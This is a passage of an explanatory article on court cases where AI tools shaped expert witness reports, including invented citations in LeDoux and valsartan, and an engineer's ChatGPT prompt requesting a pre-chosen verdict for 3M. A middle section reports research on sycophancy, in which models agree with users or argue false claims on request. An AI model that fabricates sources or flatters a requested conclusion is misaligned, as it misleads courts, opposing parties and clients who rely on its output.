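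A second expert, Ronald Shippee, cited the same articles with the same errors. Two people working separately would be unlikely to make identical mistakes, and although one could have copied the other, Cartwright suspected that the lawyer had been involved enough in drafting both reports to "jeopardize the experts' independence". At a hearing a week later, the lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). She eventually conceded that she had helped prepare the reports and that the false citations came from two AI tools, which she said she did not understand. The experts apparently had not checked the citations either, according to *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations*, a post on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog.

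### How LeDoux lost her claims

Cartwright had already excluded a different set of LeDoux's experts on 9 January, for procedural reasons. She mentioned hallucinated citations in at least one of their reports, but only in a footnote. By early February she had dismissed every claim about amphetamine adulteration. Mealey's reported in *Judge Seeks Explanation For Dozens Of Fake Cites In Tainted Supplement Case* (2026) that LeDoux sought reconsideration of a ruling that excluded experts and granted summary judgment, a judgment without a trial because one side lacks the evidence to win one.

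On 24 July Cartwright fined the lawyer $3,000 and told her to certify in every later filing that she had independently verified the citations. The lawyer's "blind trust" in the tools was no excuse, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026). Cartwright also criticised the corrections. Opposing counsel had pointed out the errors well before the court stepped in, but a "corrected" filing still contained some of them. Other corrections changed the argument. The lawyer had quoted Kababick as saying that stimulants in dietary supplements are especially prone to break down after production. She replaced this with a genuine quotation saying only that amphetamines degrade over time.

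The defendants had asked for summary judgment on the remaining claims, and LeDoux's lawyer had responded with an expert report. On 18 August, Cartwright found that the report's multiple invented citations made the expert's opinions unreliable under Rule 702, and borrowed Provinzino's phrase about shattered credibility. Without the expert, LeDoux did not have enough evidence for a trial. Cartwright dismissed the claims with prejudice, so LeDoux can't bring them again.

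The made-up footnotes do not seem to explain why LeDoux, a nurse, lost her whole case, because the August ruling came late in it. Unless Cartwright had revived the amphetamine claims, LeDoux had lost the main part of her suit months earlier, and the known reasons for excluding her experts in January were procedural.

### Two cases with no exclusion

Thomas Vanaskie, a retired appeals judge assisting the court as a special master, took a much more lenient view in litigation over valsartan, a blood pressure drug that allegedly contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. A toxicologist, Dr Sawyer, had used an AI tool to find literature, and his report contained ten false citations. Vanaskie ruled on 3 September 2025 that the false citations might justify an award of costs and hostile questions at trial, but not exclusion, because reliable methods otherwise supported Sawyer's opinions. The Volokh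 Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) reproduces the ruling and both sides' arguments.

The plaintiff's lawyers said the errors fell mostly in a two-page background section and that Sawyer had explained them openly. The defendants replied that Sawyer had first testified that the nonexistent articles were real and that he had read them, including one cited as "Yuan 2027", dated two years in the future. They also said he admitted taking wording directly from the false sources. If so, the wording probably came from the AI tool, since the articles did not exist, and the tool would then have supplied some of the science as well as the references. That would weaken the plaintiff's argument that the errors were mostly confined to background.

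No higher judge decided who was right. On 10 November the district judge excluded another of the plaintiff's experts, a cancer specialist, and both sides agreed that the claim could not survive without her. She had dismissed cirrhosis and other established risk factors as causes of the plaintiff's liver cancer, and the judge called her method "speculative, result-oriented, and unscientific", according to O'Toole Scrivo's *New Jersey District Court Excludes Unreliable Plaintiff Expert Testimony* (2026). The judge's criticisms had nothing to do with AI. Long before chatbots, American courts ended claims by excluding experts whose reasoning failed, when a party needed that expert to prove its case.

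In Utah, the court never ruled on the merits of the issue. Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care was a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for public money. The defendants included the practice Mountain West Anesthesia. The plaintiffs' billing expert revealed at his deposition that he had used ChatGPT to help draft his report, which his own side had not known. McKay (2025), in *Utah Docs Say Billing Expert's Report Rife With AI Falsehoods*, reported on 25 July that the anaesthetists had moved to bar his testimony.

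The plaintiffs withdrew the report and asked to substitute another expert. On 7 August the judge denied the motion to exclude as moot, according to Mealey's *Expert Withdrawn After AI Use Causes 'Litany' of Errors* (2025). The article lists fabricated quotations, citations and regulatory references among the report's faults. The defendants then sought their costs and a pause in the case. Willkie says the court granted the pause and dismissed the suit on 30 September, without objection from either side. The plaintiffs may have given up because of the report, settled, or had some other reason. The expert was supposed to say whether charges to Medicare and Medicaid were lawful, so invented regulations would have undermined the central part of his opinion.

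| Case | Who introduced the error | Did the source exist? | Did it bear on the opinion? | Who found it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls v. Ellison | Expert, with GPT-4o | Two did not, one did | Yes | Opposing lawyers and a law professor | Declaration excluded |
| Concord v. Anthropic | Party's lawyer, with Claude | Yes | Yes, as extra support | Opposing lawyers | One paragraph struck |
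| Khoury (Mountain West) | Expert, with ChatGPT | Some apparently did not | Probably central | Opposing lawyers | Report withdrawn, no ruling on the errors |
| Valsartan | Expert, with an unnamed tool | Some did not | Disputed | Opposing lawyers | Expert allowed |
| LeDoux v. Outliers | Lawyer, with two AI tools | Some did, some did not | Unclear | Opposing lawyers | Expert excluded, claims dismissed |

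In all five cases, opponents caught the errors before the expert or the expert's own side did. Opponents have little reason to point out errors quickly or discreetly. Dukanovic complained that the publishers could have raised the false title privately and received a correction. Kim advises defence lawyers to check every citation, tabulate the errors and watch the attempted corrections closely, because such mistakes can be "an opportunity". The advice is sound, but litigants who can't pay for this work may never discover the errors in the report against them.

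### Which differences mattered

Willkie concludes from the earlier cases that a greater error brings a greater penalty. This fits Concord, which involved one badly wrong reference, and LeDoux, which involved dozens of errors across at least five filings. It doesn't fit the other two rulings, because Provinzino excluded Hancock over three faulty citations while Vanaskie admitted Sawyer's opinions despite ten.

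Neither the existence of the source nor candour about the error is enough to explain the different outcomes. The source's existence mattered a great deal to van Keulen, but the isomer article in LeDoux was real too. Latham & Watkins produced a sworn account and the correct article within two days, whereas LeDoux's lawyer denied using AI and made misleading corrections. But Hancock also admitted his errors, and the court still excluded his declaration, while Sawyer stayed in the case even though, if the defendants are right, he testified falsely about what he had read.

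A better explanation is whether the judge had another reason to trust the opinion. Chen had answered questions at the hearing, and the opposing expert agreed with part of her range. Vanaskie thought Sawyer's method was sound apart from the citations. Provinzino had only Hancock's written account of what he had read. In LeDoux, the lawyer's part in the reports and the experts' failure to check them left little sign of independent work. This explanation fits all four rulings, but with so few rulings, we could probably have found some explanation that fit.

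Four different people made the four rulings, so it is impossible to tell how much the outcomes depended on the facts and how much on who was deciding. Vanaskie thought a jury should judge an expert's credibility after cross-examination, and he might well have admitted the LeDoux expert. Cartwright might have excluded Sawyer. The cases were also at different stages. Van Keulen was choosing a sample size and could pick a number between two proposals, but a judge deciding whether a claim goes to trial has no such middle option. An English judge could have kept the evidence and given it little weight, as happened in Cornwall Council v M.

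### Whether the client should lose the case

Under a harsh traditional rule in American law, clients answer for their lawyers' mistakes. In Link v. Wabash Railroad (1962), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit after the plaintiff's lawyer missed a conference, reasoning that the client had freely chosen the lawyer and could not escape the consequences. A client who loses this way can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but usually has to prove that the original case would have succeeded, which is difficult if the client never had a usable expert report. Suing the expert may be impossible, because courts in some states, including Washington, where LeDoux brought her case, have protected experts from such suits.

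The consequences can also fall on clients, who can rarely check an expert's bibliography and may not know that anyone used a language model. LeDoux's lawyer paid $3,000 for errors that came from the lawyer's own use of AI, while LeDoux permanently lost her remaining claims. Brewster argues that lawyers probably must tell clients when an expert relies heavily on AI. That duty would not have helped in Khoury, where the plaintiffs' side learned at the deposition that ChatGPT had been used, and it offers little protection when the lawyer is the one using AI.

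Still, defendants should not have to face a trial on an opinion with no reliable basis. The valsartan plaintiff lost because his expert could not justify her conclusion, and it would be strange to treat a claimant more gently because the bad reasoning came from a chatbot. If the opinion cannot stand without the false sources, the claim should fail in the ordinary way. If it can, excluding the expert punishes carelessness, and the judge should direct that punishment at whoever was careless.

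Judges have the means to do this. In Lexos v. Overstock, a patent case, lawyers used AI to prepare a brief defending their expert and filed it with invented quotations and citations. The judge let them delete the false material but not add anything in its place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief*. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas also sanctioned the lawyers personally, based on each one's role. The errors were in a brief, but the remedy would also work well for an expert's report. The party would keep whatever was sound but couldn't improve its filing after being caught, which answers much of the worry about deterrence in Kohls.

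A client also needs to find out in time to act. Cartwright (2026), in *LeDoux v. Outliers, Inc*, paused the case in March for up to 60 days because of concerns that the lawyer's health was impairing her work. LeDoux could use the time to consult other lawyers, including about the defendants' recent settlement offers. The pause makes the eventual dismissal less unfair, though by then a new lawyer would have inherited the damaged reports. When a judge first suspects that a lawyer has put false sources into an expert's report, the judge could easily order the lawyer to give the client a copy of the ruling and a deadline for finding a replacement expert.

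## The 3M explosion trial: a report written towards a requested conclusion

In Kohls, Concord and LeDoux, opposing lawyers found the problem by looking up references. The engineer Josh Autenrieth's report for the industrial conglomerate 3M might have passed that check, since nobody appears to have accused him of inventing a source. The problem with his report was that he had asked ChatGPT for a particular conclusion, which a Houston jury heard about in the summer of 2026.

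### The explosion and the gas detectors

Watson Grinding and Manufacturing used propylene, a flammable gas, to spray protective coatings onto metal parts. One night in January 2020, propylene leaked from a rubber hose that federal investigators later described as degraded and poorly crimped, according to *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026). About 600 gallons filled the building. *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (Casady, 2026) reports that an employee flipped a light switch at 4:24 a.m. and that the explosion killed two workers and a neighbour. The explosion also destroyed roughly 200 homes.

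Watson Grinding filed for bankruptcy within two weeks of the explosion, so its neighbours looked for other companies to sue. 3M (2026) reported in a quarterly filing that more than 1,900 claimants were suing several defendants. The claims against 3M concern gas detectors serviced by Detcon, a subsidiary 3M sold five months before the explosion.

The detectors should have signalled an industrial computer, which would have raised the alarm. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Arnold & Itkin say the detectors were never properly wired to that computer, and that the fault went uncorrected through service visits in 2017, 2018 and 2019. *Jury awarded $118 million in damages to 7 victims* (Jones, 2025) reports that lawyers in an earlier trial said a 3M technician had given the system the all-clear six months before the blast. They argued that he should have hung a red "out of service" tag on it.

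3M responded that technicians had reported the wiring fault several times and Watson Grinding's managers had ignored them. It also listed many mistakes by the factory, including an ordinary household light switch in a building with flammable gas. Watson Grinding's former chief executive agreed in court that the explosion would not have happened if employees had shut off the gas at the end of the day, as the company's safety checklist required.

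3M therefore wanted an engineer to say whether the technician had met the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonably competent technician would have taken. An honest engineer could have sided with 3M, as jurors unanimously did in a May 2026 trial.

### Seventeen minutes and 350 pages

3M hired Autenrieth, whose first name CBS News gives as Jason, through the firm KnightHawk Engineering. He charged $475 an hour and received $90,000 for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). At that rate, the fee would cover about 190 hours of work.

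On 10 June he asked ChatGPT to "create an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care and to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at watson grinding". Swift (2026), in *AI prompts in discovery*, reports that the draft came back 17 minutes later and opened in the neutral voice of an expert asked to evaluate whether the technician met the standard. The draft left the division of legal fault to the court, but then assigned 3M "0% technical causative responsibility", the percentage the prompt had requested.

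The prompt also asked ChatGPT to show how Autenrieth's background and experience suited him to give the opinion, according to Irish Legal News' *US*. In another exchange, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" He may have been testing the model, but if not, he needed a chatbot to identify the kind of equipment on which he was giving expert evidence.

When the plaintiffs' lawyers came to question him under oath at his pretrial deposition, they had a five-page document called a "citation overlay" but none of this material. One of them thought the document looked machine-written, so they asked for his conversations with ChatGPT, and the deposition stopped for three hours while somebody collected them. The prompt log was about 350 pages long.

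The share of the report that ChatGPT wrote is disputed. Irish Legal News puts it at 85% to 90%, CBS News attributes a figure of more than 80% to the plaintiffs, and Koebler says only that ChatGPT wrote significant portions. Autenrieth admitted on the stand that it had produced most of the report, though he stood by his credentials. The exact share matters less than the dispute suggests, because an engineer could study the service records, reach a view, dictate it to ChatGPT and sign a report that was almost entirely in ChatGPT's wording but still gave the engineer's own opinion. The fact that large parts of the final report were identical to ChatGPT's initial output is more damaging, because an expert who tests a draft against the evidence usually has to change it.

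3M then tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs called him as a witness instead. Exclusion was the penalty for a bad report in Kohls and LeDoux, but here it would have helped 3M, which had commissioned the report, by keeping the prompts from the jury. Texas courts have long been wary of parties who try to keep their own unfavourable experts from testifying. In Tom L. Scott v. McIlhany (1990), the state's Supreme Court refused to let settling parties put experts out of another litigant's reach by relabelling them as private consultants.

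### What four juries decided

On 10 August 2026 the jury found 3M 30% responsible. Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026) reports 24 plaintiffs. Casady's *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M* (2026), a report in the legal press, gives 30 plaintiffs and a slightly higher total. Coverage of the prompts tended to mention them alongside the verdict, which can give the impression that 3M lost because of ChatGPT.

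Other juries had already heard much the same dispute. *Jury awards $38 million to 5 victims* (Jones, 2025) reported that one returned a verdict in June 2025 against 3M and Teledyne-Detcon, the business's name after its sale. In November 2025 another jury put 49% of the fault on 3M, according to *Jury Awards $118M for Victims of Watson Grinding Explosion* (Shrake, 2025), and 49% on Watson Grinding, according to *Jury Awards $118 Million to Victims of Watson Grinding Explosion* (Moye Law Firm, 2025).

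| Verdict | Plaintiffs | Finding on 3M | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Five injured people | Partly liable, with Teledyne-Detcon | $37.9 million |
| November 2025 | Seven people affected by the blast | 49% | $118.7 million |
| May 2026 | Six business owners | Not responsible | $1.9 million, none of it against 3M |
| August 2026 | 24 survivors | 30% | $61.5 million |

The August figure falls between the two earlier percentages. Even if the prompts turned that jury against 3M, the company still did better than it had in November. The totals are even harder to compare, because they depend on how badly each group of plaintiffs was hurt. They also overstate what 3M owes. In Texas, a defendant with half the fault or less normally pays only its own share of compensatory damages, so if the whole August award falls under that rule, 3M's part is about $18.5 million.

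The prompts could still have mattered. The jurors sent the judge four notes saying that they were hopelessly deadlocked, nine to three. A civil verdict in a Texas district court needs ten votes out of twelve, so one juror changing sides could have settled the case, and a juror might well remember an expert who had asked for the answer in advance. But nobody has published an account from the jury room. The plaintiffs' lawyers presumably called Autenrieth because they thought he would help them, but in its account of the win, Arnold & Itkin credits the unwired sensors and the service visits and doesn't mention him.

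3M says it will appeal this verdict too. In its appeal from the June 2025 judgment, it argues that a technician hired for a limited job has no duty to protect strangers from the customer's other failings. If the appeal courts agree, most of the litigation will end on that question of law, regardless of the quality of the expert reports.

### Why real sources would not have helped

A report written towards a requested conclusion can pass a check that its sources exist and a check that they support its claims. Anyone who starts with the answer can search the record for real documents that fit it, cite each one accurately, and leave out the rest. An engineer could write a fully accurate report for either side from 3M's service records, because the same visits could show technicians reporting a fault or failing to insist that somebody fix it.

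The damage is to what the opinion tells a juror. A juror who can't evaluate gas detectors learns something from an expert's conclusion only if the expert might have reached a different one. In terms of odds:

odds that 3M was blameless, after the report = odds before × P(expert clears 3M, if 3M was blameless) / P(expert clears 3M, if 3M was at fault)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent engineer would clear a blameless company 80% of the time and a company at fault 20% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so if the engineer clears the company, a juror who began at even odds should move to four to one that it is blameless. An expert who has decided to clear 3M whatever the evidence shows would do so 100% of the time in either case. The ratio is then 1, so the expert's conclusion should not change the juror's odds, even if the report is well cited.

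Parts of such a report can still have value. If it cites a service record in which a technician reported the fault, the record is still real and jurors can read it. But 3M's lawyers could have shown them the record without an expert. The expert's signature was supposed to add the judgment of someone who had looked at all the evidence and could have concluded against the client.

Autenrieth's prompt would be defensible if he had spent weeks on the evidence before 10 June and concluded that 3M was blameless. "Show how" would then be a clumsily worded request for help with writing up his view. Experts often reach a view first and then write it up as persuasively as they can, and asking an AI to help with the writing is no worse than asking a colleague. The unchanged passages and his question about the equipment make it hard to believe that he had done so, though they don't rule it out. Notes,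 calculations or a marked-up deposition from before the prompt would settle the matter if they showed that he had considered the evidence against 3M and why he rejected it.

### How readily a model supplies the conclusion

A human colleague who received Autenrieth's instruction might have asked what the evidence showed. Language models are less likely to object, partly because of how companies train them. Developers ask people to compare answers, then adjust the model towards the answers they prefer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people, and the software trained to imitate their preferences, sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

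In *When helpfulness backfires*, Shan Chen, Mingye Gao and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Autenrieth's request. They asked five models to write notes warning people off a drug under one name and recommending it under the other, where one was the brand name and the other the generic. Tylenol and acetaminophen are the same drug, so a note telling patients to switch from Tylenol to acetaminophen for safety makes no sense. The researchers had confirmed that the models could match the names, but some models still wrote the note every time. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall what they knew about the drugs, the better models refused most requests.

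Models' tendency to argue for a requested conclusion is easier to measure in mathematics, where the truth of a theorem doesn't depend on who is paying. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered competition problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best of the models tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so about 70% of the time, and roughly half as often when the prompt told it to check the statement first.

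These models are a year or more old, and newer ones probably catch more false theorems, but that may not help much in a courtroom. Whether 3M was at fault had no agreed answer that a model could recall or prove, and a lawyer can legitimately ask for a defense of one side of an open dispute. A model that complied in Autenrieth's case was arguably working as it should, though it had no reliable way to check whether he had done his own job.

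The two experiments suggest a better way to use the software. Autenrieth could have given ChatGPT the service records without saying who was paying him, and asked for the strongest case on each side and the evidence that would decide between them. The answer might still have been wrong, but he would not have chosen it in advance.

### Hired experts before ChatGPT

Judges complained about hired experts long before AI could draft testimony. In Lord Abinger v Ashton (1873), the English judge Sir George Jessel said that paid experts have "a natural bias to do something serviceable for those who employ" them. He thought this bias affected honest experts too.

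It is difficult to tell from court records whether being hired by one side biases an expert, because lawyers choose experts who already agree with them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues avoided this problem by paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to score the offenders as more dangerous. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which puts the average prosecution score above about 80% of the defence scores. The gap was wider on a test that relies on the examiner's judgment than on one that mostly counts facts such as past convictions.

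Nobody had asked these experts for a particular result, and they had no long-term client to please. In a real case, lawyers also choose the expert, who may hope to be hired again. An engineer examining a failed hose has less room for interpretation than a psychologist assessing a personality. But "standard of care" is a matter of judgment, so there is little reason to think engineers are immune to the same bias.

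Autenrieth's bias can therefore be explained without AI. Swift argues that ChatGPT changed the record of it, because a client who wants a favourable report can convey that to a human expert by tone of voice, while a chatbot "can't take a hint" and needs the request in writing. This argument is persuasive about Autenrieth's own aims but weaker about his client's, because he typed the prompt and nothing published shows that 3M or its lawyers told him which answer to reach. He may have guessed what they wanted, as experts in his position usually can. Plagiarism Today, whose author also works as an expert witness, says the attempt to disqualify him suggests that 3M did not know how heavily he had relied on AI.

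Still, the software may have worsened the bias as well as recorded it. Writing a partisan report by hand can take weeks, and the writer keeps running into evidence for the other side. An expert may notice in that time that the opinion doesn't hold up, and tell the client. Finishing a draft in 17 minutes removes many of those chances. The draft also sounds balanced, which an engineer straining to please a client might not manage. No study has compared the bias of experts working with and without a language model, so any estimate of how much the software adds to the old problem is a guess.

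### Whether the other side can get the prompts

Discovery is the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. American litigants get far more from it than litigants in most countries, and without it Autenrieth's ChatGPT prompts would have stayed private.

Texas rules were unusually favourable to the plaintiffs. They let a party obtain a testifying expert's methods, evidence of "any bias of the witness", and material prepared by or for the expert in anticipation of the testimony. A prompt log fits all three descriptions fairly well. Texas also protects draft expert reports, but only in suits filed on or after 1 January 2021. The November 2025 and May 2026 trials both came from suits filed in 2020, judging by the case numbers in National Law Review's *Harris County Jury Awards $118.7 Million in Second Watson Grinding Explosion Trial* (2025) and Casady.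 If the August claims were equally old, 3M could not rely on the newer protection. Will Moye, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, later advised colleagues that they can subpoena an opponent's prompts, but in a Texas suit filed since 2021 he might have had to argue for access to them.

The same dispute would have arisen in federal court. Rule 26(b)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protects experts' drafts and their messages with lawyers. It covers a draft "regardless of the form in which the draft is recorded", but not messages about pay or about the facts and assumptions that the lawyers supplied. The committee that wrote the rule noted that opponents may ask freely about an expert's discussions of the opinion with anyone other than the lawyers, and a chatbot isn't a lawyer. The draft that ChatGPT returned to Autenrieth looks very much like a protected draft. The prompt is harder to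 classify. It could count as an early version of the report, as an instruction to an assistant, or as part of the method, and the classification might decide whether a jury sees it.

On 18 May 2026, a federal court ordered a party to disclose an expert's prompts in Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell, an environmental suit in Connecticut, treating them as part of the expert's method rather than as drafts. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, says this puts prompts in the same category as the criteria for selecting a dataset or the settings of a statistical model. It considers the precedent for doing so thin and worries about the burden of handing over every exploratory exchange. The court put the order on hold while it considered an objection, and Swift still described the order as under challenge in late August. Exlitem, a company that serves expert witnesses, tells its readers that prompts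 are now "squarely discoverable as methodology", but one suspended order is weak support for that claim. No appeals court has decided whether a prompt is a draft.

Deciding which prompts to disclose is difficult partly because experts use them for very different purposes. Some only ask for a shorter paragraph, but a prompt that tells a model which of 10,000 documents to count as relevant determines the result, and an opponent can't test the result without seeing that prompt. Autenrieth's prompt asked for a draft and also specified its conclusion, so a rule that protected all drafting prompts would hide the sentence requesting that conclusion. A better rule would protect prompts that only change wording and require disclosure of any that select evidence or state the desired finding, though somebody would have to read the log to tell them apart.

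It also matters who writes the prompts. In December 2025 the court in Concord v. Anthropic again treated lawyers' investigative prompts as work product. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) discusses the ruling as a warning to corporate lawyers. Together with the Connecticut order, the ruling creates an awkward incentive. If the other side can see an expert's prompts but not a lawyer's, a cautious firm will have the lawyer do the prompting, and the expert's independence will suffer more than it did in Houston.

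Swift expects such evidence to become scarce, because experts will learn not to tell a chatbot what they want, or will ask for five framings and choose the convenient one, which leaves no record of their aim. Exlitem now advises experts to treat every prompt as a future exhibit and to keep organised logs. An expert could follow that advice by asking better questions, or by asking the revealing ones on another account. Rules requiring experts to declare their use of AI would not by themselves have exposed Autenrieth, who could truthfully have written that ChatGPT helped with drafting.

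The lawyers who commission expert reports are best placed to prevent another one like this. Plagiarism Today suggests putting limits on AI use into the expert's contract. 3M's lawyers could also have asked Autenrieth for his logs before they served the report. Collecting the logs took three hours, and the lawyers would have seen from the 10 June prompt that they needed another engineer.

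## Matter of Weber and Ferlito v. Harbor Freight: AI as part of the expert's method

Autenrieth asked ChatGPT for a whole report with its conclusion already chosen. Other experts have asked a chatbot for something much smaller, such as a calculation or a second opinion. In October 2024, a New York judge who handles wills and trusts had to decide how much weight to give a chatbot's answer that an expert had used to check an investment figure. Six months later, a federal judge in the same state faced a similar question about an expert who had used a chatbot to check how to fasten a hammer head.

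### A holiday property in the Bahamas

Michael Weber died in 2003 and left a trust for his son Owen, with his sister Susan as trustee. The trust received a property on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which Susan sold for $485,000 in January 2022. Owen argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming a 2004 sale that left $250,000 to invest in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. Ranson wrote his one-page damages report partway through the hearing and used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations.

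Ranson could not say what he had asked Copilot, which sources it had used or how it worked. In *Matter of Weber*, the judge, Schopf (2024), noted that nobody had testified whether Copilot's calculations allowed for fund fees or tax. Schopf then asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in the fund on 31 December 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. For each answer V, the implied annual return over the period of about 16.08 years is (V / 250,000)^(1/16.08) − 1.

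| Court computer | Copilot's answer | Implied annual return |
|---|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 | 8.65% |
| Second | $948,209.63 | 8.64% |
| Third | A little over $951,000 | 8.66% |

The highest and lowest answers differ by about $2,800, or 0.3%. Schopf agreed that the variations were not large, but thought that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability into question.

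Schopf was right that something was wrong. The question has one correct answer once someone settles how to treat fees and dividends, so at least two of Copilot's three answers were wrong. But the spread between them only measures consistency. To measure accuracy, Schopf needed the correct figure, and his decision gives neither that nor Ranson's own figure. If the fund had really returned one percentage point less each year, the correct answer would have been about $818,000. All three of Copilot's answers would then have been about $130,000 too high, even though they nearly agreed.

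Repeating a question also can't reveal a mistake in the question. Schopf found that the trust had no authority over the property until January 2008 and criticised Ranson for starting in 2004, but his own prompt used the 2004 date too. At a steady 8.65% a year, the extra three years add about $213,000 to the result, roughly 75 times the spread between answers that worried him.

### Why a chatbot's answers vary

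A chatbot usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so two runs can diverge at any digit. Developers control how adventurous the choice is with a setting called temperature. If the model gives token i a score z_i, the chance of picking it is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the system picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and near zero almost always.

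Lowering the temperature doesn't guarantee identical answers. Servers process many requests together, which can change the order in which they add numbers and therefore the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks. A chatbot that searches the web may also find different pages, and the supplier may replace the model without changing the product's name. Any of these could explain the three figures in Weber. Many current chatbots would write and run a short program for such a question, which makes the arithmetic repeatable, though they might still start from different data.

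Variation alone is no reason to reject a method. Laboratories repeat measurements and report the spread, and two valuers looking at the Cat Island property could easily have differed by far more than 0.3%. But somebody has usually checked a laboratory instrument against a known standard, and nobody had done that for Copilot.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate, reliable and good enough for use in court. Copilot recommended verification by experts, and he inferred that its developers recognised the need for trained supervision. This is much weaker evidence than the three figures, because Copilot could have given the same cautious reply whether its arithmetic was good or bad.

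### The duty to disclose

Ranson insisted that experts on trustees' duties generally accept Copilot and similar tools for drafting reports. New York's Frye test requires general acceptance, but he could not name any publication to support his claim. Schopf contrasted this with People v. Wakefield, in which New York's highest court accepted DNA software in 2022 after experts had explained its formulas at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed articles. Schopf wanted evidence that specialists had examined a tool, not only that many people used it.

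He held that lawyers must disclose the use of AI before they introduce evidence that an AI system generated. Such evidence should also go through a Frye hearing, with the judge deciding how extensive it should be. He defined "assistive" material as evidence prepared with AI's help but not solely generated by it, and didn't say whether lawyers must disclose that too. Ranson's cross-checked calculation looks more assistive than generated, so the new rule may not cover the case that prompted it.

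Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, objects that no special rule was needed. An expert who values an investment in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions, and an expert who asks a chatbot should hand over the queries for the same reason. Goldman's argument is stronger in principle, but a separate AI rule has one practical advantage, since an opponent who doesn't know about the chatbot won't think to ask for the queries.

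The ruling on AI did not affect the outcome. Schopf had already found that Owen failed to prove any breach of duty, so there were no damages to calculate. He had also found problems with Ranson's work unrelated to Copilot. Ranson cited an outdated statute, left the $485,000 from the actual sale out of his damages report, and admitted skipping the analysis he called the industry standard because it cost too much. Schopf admitted both of Ranson's reports into evidence but did not believe them, so his decision was about the weight of the evidence, although commentators often describe it as an exclusion. Drug and Device Law Blog also says that Copilot generated the damages opinion, but the decision describes a cross-check.

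### The axe

Joseph Ferlito bought a splitting maul, a heavy axe for splitting wood, from the retailer Harbor Freight. Several months later he was hanging it up when the head came off and injured his nose and left eye. He blamed the design, while Harbor Freight blamed misuse and pointed to a large crack in the handle. Ferlito's expert, Mark Lehnert, had no engineering degree but held more than a dozen patents and had spent decades designing and manufacturing power tools. Lehnert thought the adhesive didn't hold the head firmly enough and the manufacturer should have put an aluminium pin through the head and handle.

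After finishing his report, Lehnert asked ChatGPT about the best way to secure a hammer head to a handle. He testified that he was "quite amazed" when the answer confirmed his opinion. Harbor Freight argued that this query, along with his lack of qualifications and published sources, made him unfit to testify.

Judge Brown (2025) disagreed in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc*, finding that Lehnert's experience of joining different materials applied to a simple hand tool. Lehnert had not tested his design, but he had identified other mauls on sale that used a pin, and earlier cases treat an existing product as an adequate substitute for a test. Harbor Freight's lawyers could question him in front of the jury about his lack of published sources. Lehnert had consulted ChatGPT only after writing the report and said he had not relied on it. Brown saw no sign that it had supplied false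 authorities or impaired Lehnert's judgment.

Brown was more troubled by Lehnert's exaggerations. Lehnert had called himself an engineer and implied that Harbor Freight breached an international standard, then indicated that no such standard existed. He had come close to inventing a source, though no software was involved. Brown told Ferlito's lawyer to prepare Lehnert more carefully for trial.

### How far corroboration helps

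Law firms often compare the two cases. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* calls it crucial that Lehnert drew on his experience to write the report and used the chatbot only afterwards. The cases suggest that an expert may use a chatbot to corroborate an opinion reached independently, but may not rely on an answer that nobody can explain.

The facts fit this distinction less neatly than the summaries do, because Ranson also used the chatbot as a check. A better way to distinguish the cases is by what remains of each opinion without the AI answer. Lehnert still had his experience and the pinned mauls, while Ranson had a calculation that started in the wrong year and used a fund the trustee might never have chosen. Neither result would have changed if the expert had not used a chatbot. Brown therefore accepted an expert who had used ChatGPT, without accepting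 ChatGPT itself as a method.

The corroboration itself may be worth very little. Models tend to agree with their users, so an expert who mentions the preferred answer in the question will often get it back. Brown doesn't quote Lehnert's prompt, so readers can't tell whether Lehnert did this. Even a neutral prompt doesn't make the model's answer independent confirmation, since the model may have been trained on the same trade literature the expert learned from.

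Experts can also choose which answers to report. Suppose a model agrees with an expert half the time, at random. An expert who asks up to three times and stops at the first agreement will get agreement in 87.5% of cases (1 − 0.5³), even though the model's answers are unrelated to the facts. The report may then mention only the query that produced agreement.

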